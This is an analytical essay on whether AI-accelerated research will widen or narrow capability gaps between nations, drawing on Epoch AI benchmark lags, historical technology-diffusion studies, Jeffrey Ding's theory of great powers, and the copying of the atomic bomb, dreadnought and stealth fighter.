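# Will AI-Accelerated Research Widen or Shrink Capability Gaps Between Nations?

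## What a capability gap between nations is and how it is measured

A capability gap between nations is a difference in what two countries can do with a technology. In artificial intelligence, the United States leads and China is the closest follower. AI systems now do part of the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems. This could entrench the leader, whose AI systems are better at that work. It could also help followers, which can study what the leader has built instead of rediscovering everything themselves.

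*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, describes the two views behind these expectations. On one view, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which finds uses across most of the economy and improves as it spreads. Early leads shrink as rivals invest, imitate and move resources into the new field, and the main uncertainty is how fast this happens. On the other view, AI is different because a good AI system can help build a better one, or earn the money to pay for the next data centre. Rivals might never close a lead that grows in this way. Sytsma criticises both sides for arguing mostly from intuition, with no shared way of telling a temporary lead from a lasting one.

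The extreme form of the second view involves a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead, in technology and other things, big enough for complete world domination. By Bostrom's reckoning, which Katja Grace summarised in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the front-runners in some past technological races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If progress accelerates steeply during the race, even a project that started just behind may be far inferior when the first one reaches superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied, in a guest section of Grace's summary, that new technologies usually diffuse. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world put together, and it normally earns more by selling the technology than by hiding it. A team with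 a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), accepted Christiano's view that progress would be gradual but argued that the danger remained. Kokotajlo claimed that during the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered them. If AI makes history run 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough. A project could build up such a lead by using everyone's public discoveries while keeping its own secret, because leaks and spying would still happen at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo put the chance of a decisive advantage arising this way at 30 percent or more, but later withdrew the argument for a reason that depends on how a lead is measured.

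### What a country can lead in

A country can lead in AI in at least three ways, although Bostrom and Kokotajlo both write about a lead as if it were one quantity. It can have the best frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at the time. It can have the most compute, the processing power to train models and run copies of them. And it can use AI more widely than other countries do in its economy and armed forces. Sytsma's model has a separate gap for each of these, under the names technology quality, hardware capacity and deployment intensity.

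The number of copies of a model matters because a country can run as many as its chips allow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI becomes able to do most kinds of work, the amount of AI a country can run will determine its economic power much as labour does today. A country with slightly worse models and far more chips might then get more done. Having good models does not guarantee that a country will use them widely. Grace argues that a great deal of AI capability can exist without giving anyone a strategic advantage, because many separate parties control the copies. A government does not automatically control what the companies on its territory have built.

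Model quality is the easiest of the three to put on a common scale, so it is a useful example of how the measures work.

### Time lag and level gap

The gap between a leading nation and a follower can be expressed as a level gap or a time lag. The level gap is the difference in their capability on the same date. The time lag can be backward-looking, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present capability, or forward-looking, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability.

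The backward lag and the level gap can be calculated from a list of dated test scores. The research group Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The French company Mistral AI released Mistral Medium 3.5, which scores 142.5, on 28 April 2026. OpenAI's o1 had passed that score on 17 December 2024, so the French model trailed the frontier by a little over sixteen months. The best score on the list when Mistral Medium 3.5 came out was 161.7, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, so the level gap was about 19 points. The forward lag can't be calculated from these scores because it depends on how fast Mistral improves.

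These readings are rough. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the Mistral model's score is 139.7 to 145.3. If the true score is at the top of that range, the first American models to match it date from April 2025, which shortens the lag to about a year. The list also covers only models that outsiders can test. AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, as Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI*, so the real frontier is somewhat ahead of the published one.

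The gap in level is roughly the lag in time multiplied by the pace of progress. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 14 points a year from then on, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. At 14 points a year, a follower seven months behind the frontier trails by about 8 points (7/12 × 14). At 6 points a year, the same lag would be a gap of 3.5 points. If progress doubles to 28 points a year and the lag stays at seven months, the gap grows to about 16 points.

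Whether the lag does stay at seven months depends on when the follower gets the faster pace. Suppose the leader's pace doubles on some date, from 14 to 28 points a year. A year later the two countries could stand in quite different relations:

| What happens to the follower's pace | Backward lag | Forward lag | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doubles on the same day as the leader's | 3.5 months | 3.5 months | 8 points |
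| It doubles seven months after the leader's | 7 months | 7 months | 16 points |
| It never doubles | 9.5 months | 19 months | 22 points |

The middle case is easy to misread. The leader speeds up on reaching a certain level, and the follower speeds up on reaching the same level seven months later. During those seven months, the leader gains 16 points and the follower gains 8, so the gap widens by 8 points. The backward lag, meaning how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, stays at seven months throughout, so reporting only the lag would suggest that nothing had changed. If the follower never speeds up, the two versions of the lag also differ. The follower is where the leader was nine and a half months ago, but at its own slower pace it will need nineteen months to reach the leader's current level.

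Kokotajlo made this mistake in a 2019 argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo explained that the argument had confused a lead in hoarded ideas (a level gap) with a lead in clock time. The review compares two identical cars that accelerate up the same ramp to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. (With a constant acceleration *a* and a delay of *T* seconds, the distance *t* seconds after the first car's start is *aTt* − *aT*²/2, which keeps rising with *t*.) The cars represent projects that each rely only on their own discoveries. If the leading project instead makes only 10 percent of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90 percent from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows a little, but the lead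 in seconds shrinks sharply.

A general acceleration therefore shortens leads measured in time, unless the leader produces a large part of the acceleration. Kokotajlo now thought that, for a project contributing only a small share, keeping a three-year lead through very fast progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. A single company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the outset would probably still have enough for a decisive advantage. The review also reports that Christiano thought it quite possible for a major power, as opposed to a company, to get far enough ahead to win a war easily.

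A reader of the review asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe", and suspected that a model built that way would be better. There is a good case for this, because a battle depends on how much better one side's ships are that day. In the 2019 essay's example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because of iron-hulled steamships. A navy ten years behind would have been in little danger in an age when ships hardly changed, but in 1860 it was helpless. The time lag measures how long the leader will have a capability to itself, and so how long everyone has to prepare before others get it.

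### Research done by AI

The doubling of pace in the example is invented, but automated AI research, which might cause such a doubling, is already under way. It is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work that improves AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which mostly means writing code and assembling data. They then run the experiments, sometimes across many machines, and analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. AI can do a little of this, as when a researcher asks a model for hypotheses, or all of it, as when a team of AI agents carries out a project from start to finish.

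When AI does AI research, a better model finds improvements that lead to a still better one, and the cycle repeats. Many copies can work in parallel, day and night, as long as there are chips to run them on. But experiments need chips too, which limits how many ideas a laboratory can test. The net result is the speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI improves with automated research than without it. At the July 2025 workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report, participants with firm opinions split into those who expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems and those who expected slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

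Such a feedback loop widens the level gap, perhaps enormously, but it does not necessarily lengthen the time lag. If a country's pace depends only on how good its own models are, the follower will pass through the same levels at the same speeds as the leader did, seven months later, as in the case of the two cars. The lag lengthens only if the follower gets less out of equally good models, most obviously because it has fewer chips, and it shortens only if the follower gets something from outside, usually the leader's results.

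### Why followers can be faster

Economic historians have long observed that latecomers can outpace leaders. Karl Marx had written that the more developed country shows the less developed one a picture of its own future. Alexander Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth. Germany broadly followed England's path, but backward countries, once they started, often industrialised at a different speed and by different means. Albert Fishlow's 2003 review essay on the book summarises the theory that the later a country starts, the more it relies on advanced technology borrowed from abroad, and the faster it grows once industrialisation takes off. It also finds substitutes for things the pioneer had but it lacks. England could leave industrialisation to the market, Germany raised the capital through large banks, and in Russia, which was further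 behind, the state had to take on much of the task. Economists call these the advantages of backwardness.

Catching up is not automatic, and Fishlow points out that Gerschenkron's theory has little room for the many countries that never did. Moses Abramovitz's *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986) examined a century of productivity figures for countries that industrialised. Those that started lower tended to grow faster, but the convergence was strong only in the first 25 years after the Second World War. Abramovitz argued that to catch up rapidly, a country must be "technologically backward but socially advanced" (quoted in Andersson and Palacio 2017), with the education and institutions to use what others have invented. Andersson and Palacio add that scholars still do not agree on what these social capabilities are or how to measure them. The economists Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes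 argue that the chance to catch up can expire, because once modern research and development exists, a country may have only a limited time to build the institutions that support it.

To copy a technology, a country needs people with the right skills, the right equipment, and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that blueprints don't convey. According to Kokotajlo, England tried by law to keep its early industrial technology at home but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out expertise along with the drawings. Drawings are less useful without that expertise. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but still needed four more years to build a bomb.

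AI is unusual because a finished model is a file. A country that obtains the file and has the chips to run it gains the capability at once. Making the next model takes more than the file. Chan and colleagues describe supervising a large training run as relying on rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and Kokotajlo thought that progress in AI owed much to a few unusually able people talking face to face.

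## How long technologies took to spread between countries, from steam to the internet

Over the past two centuries, poor countries have adopted new technologies with less and less delay, but the gap in how much rich and poor countries use them has grown. This happened with ordinary inventions such as telephones and tractors.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn developed the method behind this finding. Earlier researchers usually measured the share of possible users who had adopted an invention, such as the farmers in a district who planted hybrid maize. That share follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as the last holdouts adopt. But it counts a firm with one computer the same as a firm with a thousand. Their 2008 paper, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, instead measured how much of each technology a country had, such as the tonnage of its ships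 or the number of its trucks.

### Reading a diffusion curve

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) illustrates its method with the fleets of Britain and Indonesia. It plots each country's tonnage of steam and motor ships per unit of GDP, year by year, on a log scale. Indonesia's curve has much the same shape as Britain's, but is 131 years later and 0.9 log units lower.

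The shift to the right reflects a difference in adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. The downward shift reflects a difference in intensity of use. Because the scale is logarithmic, a downward shift of 0.9 means Indonesia ends up with about 41 percent as much shipping as Britain, relative to the size of their economies (e^−0.9 ≈ 0.41).

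Vietnam adopted personal computers about 11 years after the United States, a much shorter lag than Indonesia's behind Britain in adopting steamships. But relative to income, Vietnam is on course to have only about 20 percent as many computers as the United States.

The backward-looking lag, which is how long a country takes to reach another's earlier level of use, can be longer than the adoption lag, which is the difference in when the technology arrived. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, reports that Vietnam reached the 1980 US level of computer use in 1994. This 14-year lag is three years longer than the adoption lag because a country that uses a technology less intensively takes longer to reach any given level.

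Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, and many begin decades afterwards. Comin and Hobijn therefore infer the date from how sharply the curve bends. In simplified form, their equation is

*m* = *a* + *bt* + *c* ln(*t* − *T*)

Here *m* is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, adjusted for the country's income, *t* is the year and *T* is the year of adoption. Comin and Hobijn use American data to estimate *b* and *c*, which depend on the technology but are the same in every country. The height of each country's curve is set by *a*, which is specific to that country.

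The slope of this curve is *b* + *c*/(*t* − *T*). The second term adds *c*/10 to yearly growth ten years after adoption, but only *c*/50 after fifty years. If one country's curve is steeper than another's in the same year, that country adopted the technology later. The economic reasoning is that the more versions of a technology a country already has, the less it gains from the next one.

For merchant ships, this method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japan's curve is steeper than Argentina's, which indicates that Japan started later. It is also higher, because Japan ended up using more ships. The equation fits Japan badly because the Second World War destroyed almost all of its merchant fleet.

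Adoption lags are measured from a technology's invention, so even leading countries have them. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, which gives the United States a lag of 25 years. An average lag of about 40 years therefore does not mean that the average country was 40 years behind the leader.

### Who caught up

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. The average adoption lag was 47 years and the median was 35. In the published article, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the average is 45. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation in lags, while differences between countries explained only 18 percent.

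Newer technologies also spread faster. The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country fell by 4.3 years for every decade later the technology was invented. The trend was about as strong before 1950 as after, so computers and post-war globalisation can't have started it.

Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 pairs of a country and a technology, but these estimates use only 836. Most of the pairs they excluded implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention, which tends to happen when records are noisy or begin late. They suspect that the oldest and slowest technologies were excluded most often in poor countries, which would make those countries' lags look too short.

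The countries famous for catching up economically also began adopting new technologies with shorter delays. Japan took up steamships about as late as Latin America did, but it adopted later nineteenth-century inventions as quickly as other industrial countries, and twentieth-century ones more quickly than most of them. Between 1870 and 1980, its income per head rose from 42 percent of the average for today's rich countries to 26 percent above that average.

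Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted those invented since 1950 about as fast as rich countries did. Latin America adopted the older technologies faster than average and the newer ones more slowly. In *Technology Diffusion and Postwar Growth* (2010), Comin and Hobijn found that the countries that caught up most with the United States after the Second World War were those that sped up their adoption of new technologies.

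A follower country can close an adoption lag within a generation or two, but it may still use the technology less than the leader does.

### Shorter lags, less use

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, final manuscript 2017, published 2018) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the spinning mule of 1779 to the internet, which it dates to 1983. It compared 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan, with the rest.

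Their average adoption lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 for spinning machines to 6 for the internet. They then fitted one trend line to the lags and another to the intensity of use. Reading three dates off those lines gives the following picture:

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Difference | Intensity of use elsewhere (West = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55% |
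| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 14 years | 37% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 3 years | 24% |

The difference in adoption lag between Western and non-Western countries almost disappeared, while intensity of use outside the West fell by more than half relative to Western levels. The internet fits this pattern, with use in the median non-Western country at about a third of the Western level, according to Comin's 2014 summary, *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*.

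The fall in intensity might have been a single drop around 1860 instead of the steady decline that the straight lines show, although Comin and Mestieri found that a steady decline fits somewhat better.

Non-Western countries use technologies at about 36 percent of Western intensity on average, not the 47 percent that most people quote from this work. The higher figure is an average of 1,189 cases, including 306 for Western countries, which score 100 percent by construction. The lower figure leaves those 306 out.

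### The effect on incomes

In 1820, average income per head in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. Comin and Mestieri put their trends in how late countries adopt technologies and how much they use them into a model of economic growth in which Western countries and the rest differ only in those two ways. The income gap in the model widened by a factor of 2.95, compared with 3.9 in the historical data, so the model accounts for about 75 percent of the divergence.

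Other runs of the model hold one trend at its pre-industrial level and let the other change. With intensity of use held fixed, the income ratio in 2000 is almost the same as in 1820. With adoption lags held fixed, the gap grows by a factor of 3.5. In the nineteenth century, long lags and low intensity each produced about half of the divergence. In the twentieth, shrinking lags narrowed the income gap, but falling intensity widened it by more.

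The share depends on the assumptions. The estimate in the 2013 version of the paper was 80 percent, or 67 percent if demand for technology does not rise strictly in proportion to income.

A more serious limitation is that low intensity doesn't explain why people use a technology less. The measure combines the effects of everything that keeps people from using it, such as taxes, poor roads for cars, scarce credit or a lack of skills. Comin and Mestieri say they do not try to explain why intensity diverged.

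In the 2014 summary, Comin guesses that the missing factor is knowledge. People learn to use a technology by using the one before it, and schools teach what local firms already do. A country that is good at using one generation of machines is therefore better prepared for the next. The industrial revolution gave early adopters a head start in this experience, and their advantage accumulated.

Comin concludes that poor countries rarely leapfrog, or skip a stage and reach the frontier. The argument fits Abramovitz's view that catching up depends on a country's social capabilities, and it defines those capabilities more specifically.

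### Whether digital technology is different

Fink and colleagues added six technologies to the list: electric cars, solar power, wind power, and the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. With 31 technologies and again 139 countries, they get an average adoption lag of 41 years. They put intensity of use in developing economies at 53 percent of the level in advanced ones, but that average also includes the advanced economies. Without them it is about 43 percent, close to the 44 percent they get when they estimate the two groups separately.

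More hopefully, Fink and colleagues find that the divergence in intensity has reversed for technologies invented since 1990. They estimate intensity in developing economies at 110 percent of the advanced level for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. They see this as a sign that digital technologies may narrow old gaps.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Those three mobile networks are the only post-1990 technologies in the data, and their figures count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people who can't afford a phone. Coverage also can't exceed 100 percent, so a poor country with full coverage can easily score higher relative to its income than a rich one. The same method gives 43 percent for mobile phones themselves and 44 percent for the internet, even when the average includes advanced economies.

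Generative AI reached first use across countries faster than any earlier technology. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70 percent of ChatGPT traffic at launch, but its share fell to about 25 percent within a month and later settled near 20. By mid-2023 ChatGPT had about 500 million users a month. A technology that runs in a web browser can have an adoption lag of days. If it arrives almost everywhere at once, countries then differ in how much they use it.

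### Ding's theory of great powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that intensity of use has also decided which great power leads the world economy. He thinks the important technologies are general-purpose ones, such as electricity. The country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy becomes more productive overall, even if someone else invented it. Ding disputes the "leading sector" theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating invention in a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting the profits while its monopoly lasts.

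*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a roundtable on Ding's book, with a reply from Ding. The book's argument rests on three historical contests.

The first is Britain's rise during the industrial revolution, which Ding attributes to the spread of machinery across many trades rather than the dominance of any single industry. Britain had many mechanical and civil engineers, and associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes held evening lectures for people who worked during the day.

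In the late nineteenth century, the United States overtook Britain as the economic leader, even though Germany had better scientists and led the world in chemicals. Under the leading-sector theory, Germany should have taken the lead. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers used in one industry after another. The United States also applied basic chemical processes across more industries than Germany did, although it had not made the discoveries behind them.

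Japan failed to overtake the United States, though many people expected it to in the 1980s, when Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries. Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, including its services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Comin and Hobijn's estimates are compatible with this account. They show that Japan adopted twentieth-century technologies about as early as the United States did, so if Japan fell short, it was in how much it used computers.

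According to Ding, the winners all had a wide base of ordinary engineering skill. Ding calls this skill infrastructure, meaning the schools and training that produce many people who can adapt a new technology to a particular business. Its form changed from evening lectures in the first industrial revolution to computer science degrees in the third. A chapter on software engineering and the spread of computers tests the idea statistically on a larger set of countries.

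### The critics

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, accepts Ding's history but doubts its use for the future. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. If the gains take decades to appear, a shift in power is under way long before any government has a reason to act. Drezner also finds little discussion of politics in the book, although the spread of a technology always creates losers who may resist it.

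Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen argue that Ding does not specify which schools or training systems count as good, and so risks calling a system effective just because the technology spread. They also want more attention to governments that block a technology and to countries that depend on foreign suppliers.

Ding concedes that the institutions need more study, but maintains that their function has stayed the same though their form has changed. Ding also suggests that decentralised education systems may respond faster when demand for skills shifts.

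David Kang disputes the Japanese example. He thinks population and Japan's failure to reform explain the outcome better than the spread of computers does. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per head to match the American economy. China has four times as many people as the United States and could match its total output with a quarter of the income per head.

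Ding argues that power depends on both size and efficiency. In the early 1990s, Japan's income per head peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent. China's total output is now about 65 percent of the American level. By that standard, China still has further to go than Japan did.

Ding's two figures for Japan, 85 percent of American income per head and 71 percent of American output, can't both rest on the same price comparison. Japan had half the American population, so 85 percent of American income per head would give it about 43 percent of American output. The strong yen of those years probably explains much of the 71 percent figure. Japan was a smaller challenger than Ding suggests, and one failed challenge by a smaller country is weak evidence for a general theory. The German case is stronger because the leader in science lost to a country that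 was good at applying it.

### AI in the United States and China

Ding's book applies the theory to AI and concludes that the United States is better placed than China. Ding finds China behind in software engineering skills, business use of AI and the general uptake of information technology. The usual evidence for China's strength, which is its research spending, scientific papers and patents, measures invention. In a 2023 paper that Lawfare summarises, Ding had already argued that China is much weaker at spreading technologies than most observers assume.

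China's government has since made broad use of AI an official goal. In August 2025 its State Council set out AI Plus, a programme to bring AI into industry, research, consumer products and public services. The plan calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets are much closer to Ding's prescription than a plan to dominate one industry would be, but they don't show how widely AI is actually used.

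By mid-2025, the shares of people in China and the United States who had tried generative AI were not far apart. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. A survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 54.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it that August. The Chinese percentage includes children and the very old, so adjusting for age would remove much of the difference. China had several times as many users in total.

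Counts like these have the same weakness as the old S-curves, because a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as a programmer who runs agents all day. Intensity of use, which mattered most in Comin and Mestieri's history, is harder to observe. It was still low in the leading country, the United States, where a Census Bureau survey from the same summer found that only about one firm in ten was using AI to produce goods or services. Ding's prediction concerns this kind of use, so the user counts neither confirm nor refute it.

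AI could also weaken the mechanism that Ding relies on. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and so drives its own spread. The supply of ordinary engineers limited how fast electricity and computers spread, because engineers had to redesign factories and write software. If AI agents can do that work, a country short of engineers could use agents instead, but it would need enough chips to run them and firms willing to reorganise around them.

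The speed of spread would also change. The technologies in Ding's earlier cases took decades to spread, partly because training a generation of engineers takes that long. Businesses still need people who know both the technology and the job, which favours Ding's view in the short run.

### Using a technology and building the next one

Almost everything in this record concerns the use of technologies rather than the ability to make them. A country could run steamships without a shipyard, and most countries that use the internet make none of its equipment. Vietnam's 11-year lag in computers measures how late computers arrived there, not when Vietnam could have designed a processor, which might be decades later or never. A country could therefore adopt AI quickly and still take a long time to gain the ability to train a frontier model.

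The ability to build a technology and the ability to use it widely affect each other. If Comin is right that using one technology teaches people how to handle its successor, wide use also prepares a country to build. Revenue from users also pays for research. But in Ding's account, Germany was better than the United States at invention and worse at application, so a country can have one strength without the other. If AI systems come to do much of the research on AI, a leader could move further ahead in building models while the use of older models evens out across the world.

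Using the lags as a forecast is also a problem because they cover only technologies that spread. Comin and Mestieri chose technologies that had broad data for both rich and poor countries, and Fink and colleagues followed them. An invention that stayed in one country could not have qualified, so the average lag of 41 years doesn't show how often technologies fail to spread.

The comparison between Western and non-Western countries is also a poor model for the United States and China. The non-Western average covers more than a hundred countries, many of them very poor, whereas China has a large industrial base and trains its own frontier models. Japan and the four East Asian economies are better precedents. They caught up much faster than the non-Western average, but mostly in civilian goods such as trucks, telephones and steel furnaces, which their makers had good reason to sell abroad.

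## How far rivals could copy the atomic bomb, the dreadnought and the stealth fighter

Governments try to keep new weapons to themselves, so weapons are a better guide than civilian goods to how long a country can guard a technology. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic bomb. Imperial Germany took three to five years to match the dreadnought, a new type of British battleship. China's first stealth fighter entered service twelve years after the American F-22, even though China had stolen many designs, and China is still working on the engine it wants for the plane.

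### The Soviet bomb

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed 49 months later, on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had expected it to take almost twice as long. Declassified documents collected by Burr (2009) show that in 1948 the director of the CIA told President Truman that the most probable date was mid-1953 and that mid-1950 was only remotely possible. CIA analysts repeated the 1953 estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it.

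Scientists disagreed widely about when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, physicists who worked through the question in 1946 settled on five years, or about 1951. But Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had run one of the American bomb project's main laboratories, said in 1948 that it would not be surprising if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

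Spies partly explain how quickly the Soviet Union built its bomb. The most useful was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed theirs. Fuchs described implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates, and supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its components and main dimensions, according to the Carnegie Corporation's summary (1995) of historian David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. Other spies included Oscar Seborer, whom historians identified only recently (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019).

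Burr, drawing on Holloway, estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. *Catching Fuchs*, in History Today, estimates that Fuchs alone saved it six months to two years. Without any spies, the Soviet bomb would probably have come between early 1950 and the summer of 1951, still well before the Americans had forecast. Espionage explains at most about half of the forecasters' error. They also underestimated Soviet science and industry.

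Knowing that a bomb was possible may have helped as much as the sketch did. Soviet agents had been sending reports on the American project for years, yet Soviet research was still far behind in 1944, according to a review of Holloway's book in The Independent. Stalin authorised a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to ask for anything he needed. Kurchatov then followed the American route, according to The New York Review of Books. Soviet scientists later admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing dead ends, but said they still had to answer many questions themselves.

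The spies could not supply uranium or plutonium. The Soviet Union, which the war had just devastated, had to mine and refine uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, mentions start-up problems at both the plutonium reactor and the uranium enrichment plant. Hundreds of thousands of prisoners worked in the mines and elsewhere in the project, according to Kirkus Reviews.

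Three more countries tested atomic bombs over the next fifteen years, and all four followers went on to develop hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion.

| Country | First atomic test | Years after the US | First full hydrogen bomb test | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 3.1 |
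| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.0 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | August 1968 | 15.8 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | June 1967 | 14.6 |

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain had lawful access to much of the information the Soviet Union had to steal. Britain still tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did, because it started its own programme later and spent far less on it. This suggests that industrial effort mattered more than access to secrets.

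The lag behind the United States was shorter for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb in every case except France's. The Soviet Union had also tested a simpler bomb, partly powered by fusion, in August 1953, only nine months after the American test. Spies contributed less to the Soviet hydrogen bomb than to the Soviet atomic bomb, and Kirkus's review of Holloway calls it largely a home-grown achievement. By then the Soviet Union had its own reactors and experienced weapons designers. China took 32 months to go from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, compared with more than seven years for the United States.

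### Why the monopoly did not become dominance

For four years the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. It did not turn this monopoly into lasting control partly because it had few bombs (about nine in 1946 and about fifty in 1948). That was probably too few to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union, which had a huge army within reach of western Europe. To use the monopoly, an American president would have had to start another world war, and the official forecasts suggested there was no hurry.

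Once the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, it did not need to match the American arsenal. According to Burr, it had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. The United States had more than 400 by 1951, and its lead was still growing. Yet both governments had already changed their behaviour. Stalin felt confident enough to back North Korea's plan to invade the South, and American officials wrote NSC 68, a report that called for massive military spending. A few bombs that might get through make it very dangerous to attack their owner, so the gap in numbers mattered less and less as it widened.

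Unlike a bomb, an AI system can also help design its successor, so the American experience after 1945 offers only limited reassurance about a four-year monopoly in AI.

### Battleships and stealth fighters

The Soviet Union copied the bomb in the 1940s, but weapons may have become harder to copy since then. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that imitating a weapon is cheaper and faster than inventing it only under two conditions. The imitator must be able to acquire the necessary skills and factories easily (absorptive capacity), and the inventor's know-how must reach the imitator before the weapon is obsolete. The paper therefore rejects the common assumption that latecomers in military technology enjoy Gerschenkron's "advantages of backwardness."

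Growing complexity has undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 needed 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 1.7 million. Every added part can interfere with the others, and engineers find out how mostly by testing. On a stealth aircraft, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make the plane visible to radar. Engineers often can't write down everything they learn this way, and a project employs too many of them for a single defector to matter much. More than 6,000 worked on the F-35, a later American stealth fighter.

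Stolen plans are of limited use to a country that can't manufacture what they describe. The Soviet Union learned through a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. A country can even lose the ability to make something it invented. The United States took ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because the records were poor and most of the experts had left.

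Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to copy a rival's weapon. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a fast battleship with only big guns, which made all existing battleships obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval chief, Admiral Tirpitz, had resisted larger ships because of their cost. German yards had known about the idea since 1903 but kept designing the older type until late 1905. Even so, Germany matched the British ships within three to five years. Its companies were making modern turbines by 1910–11, and six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. Gilli and Gilli report that 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

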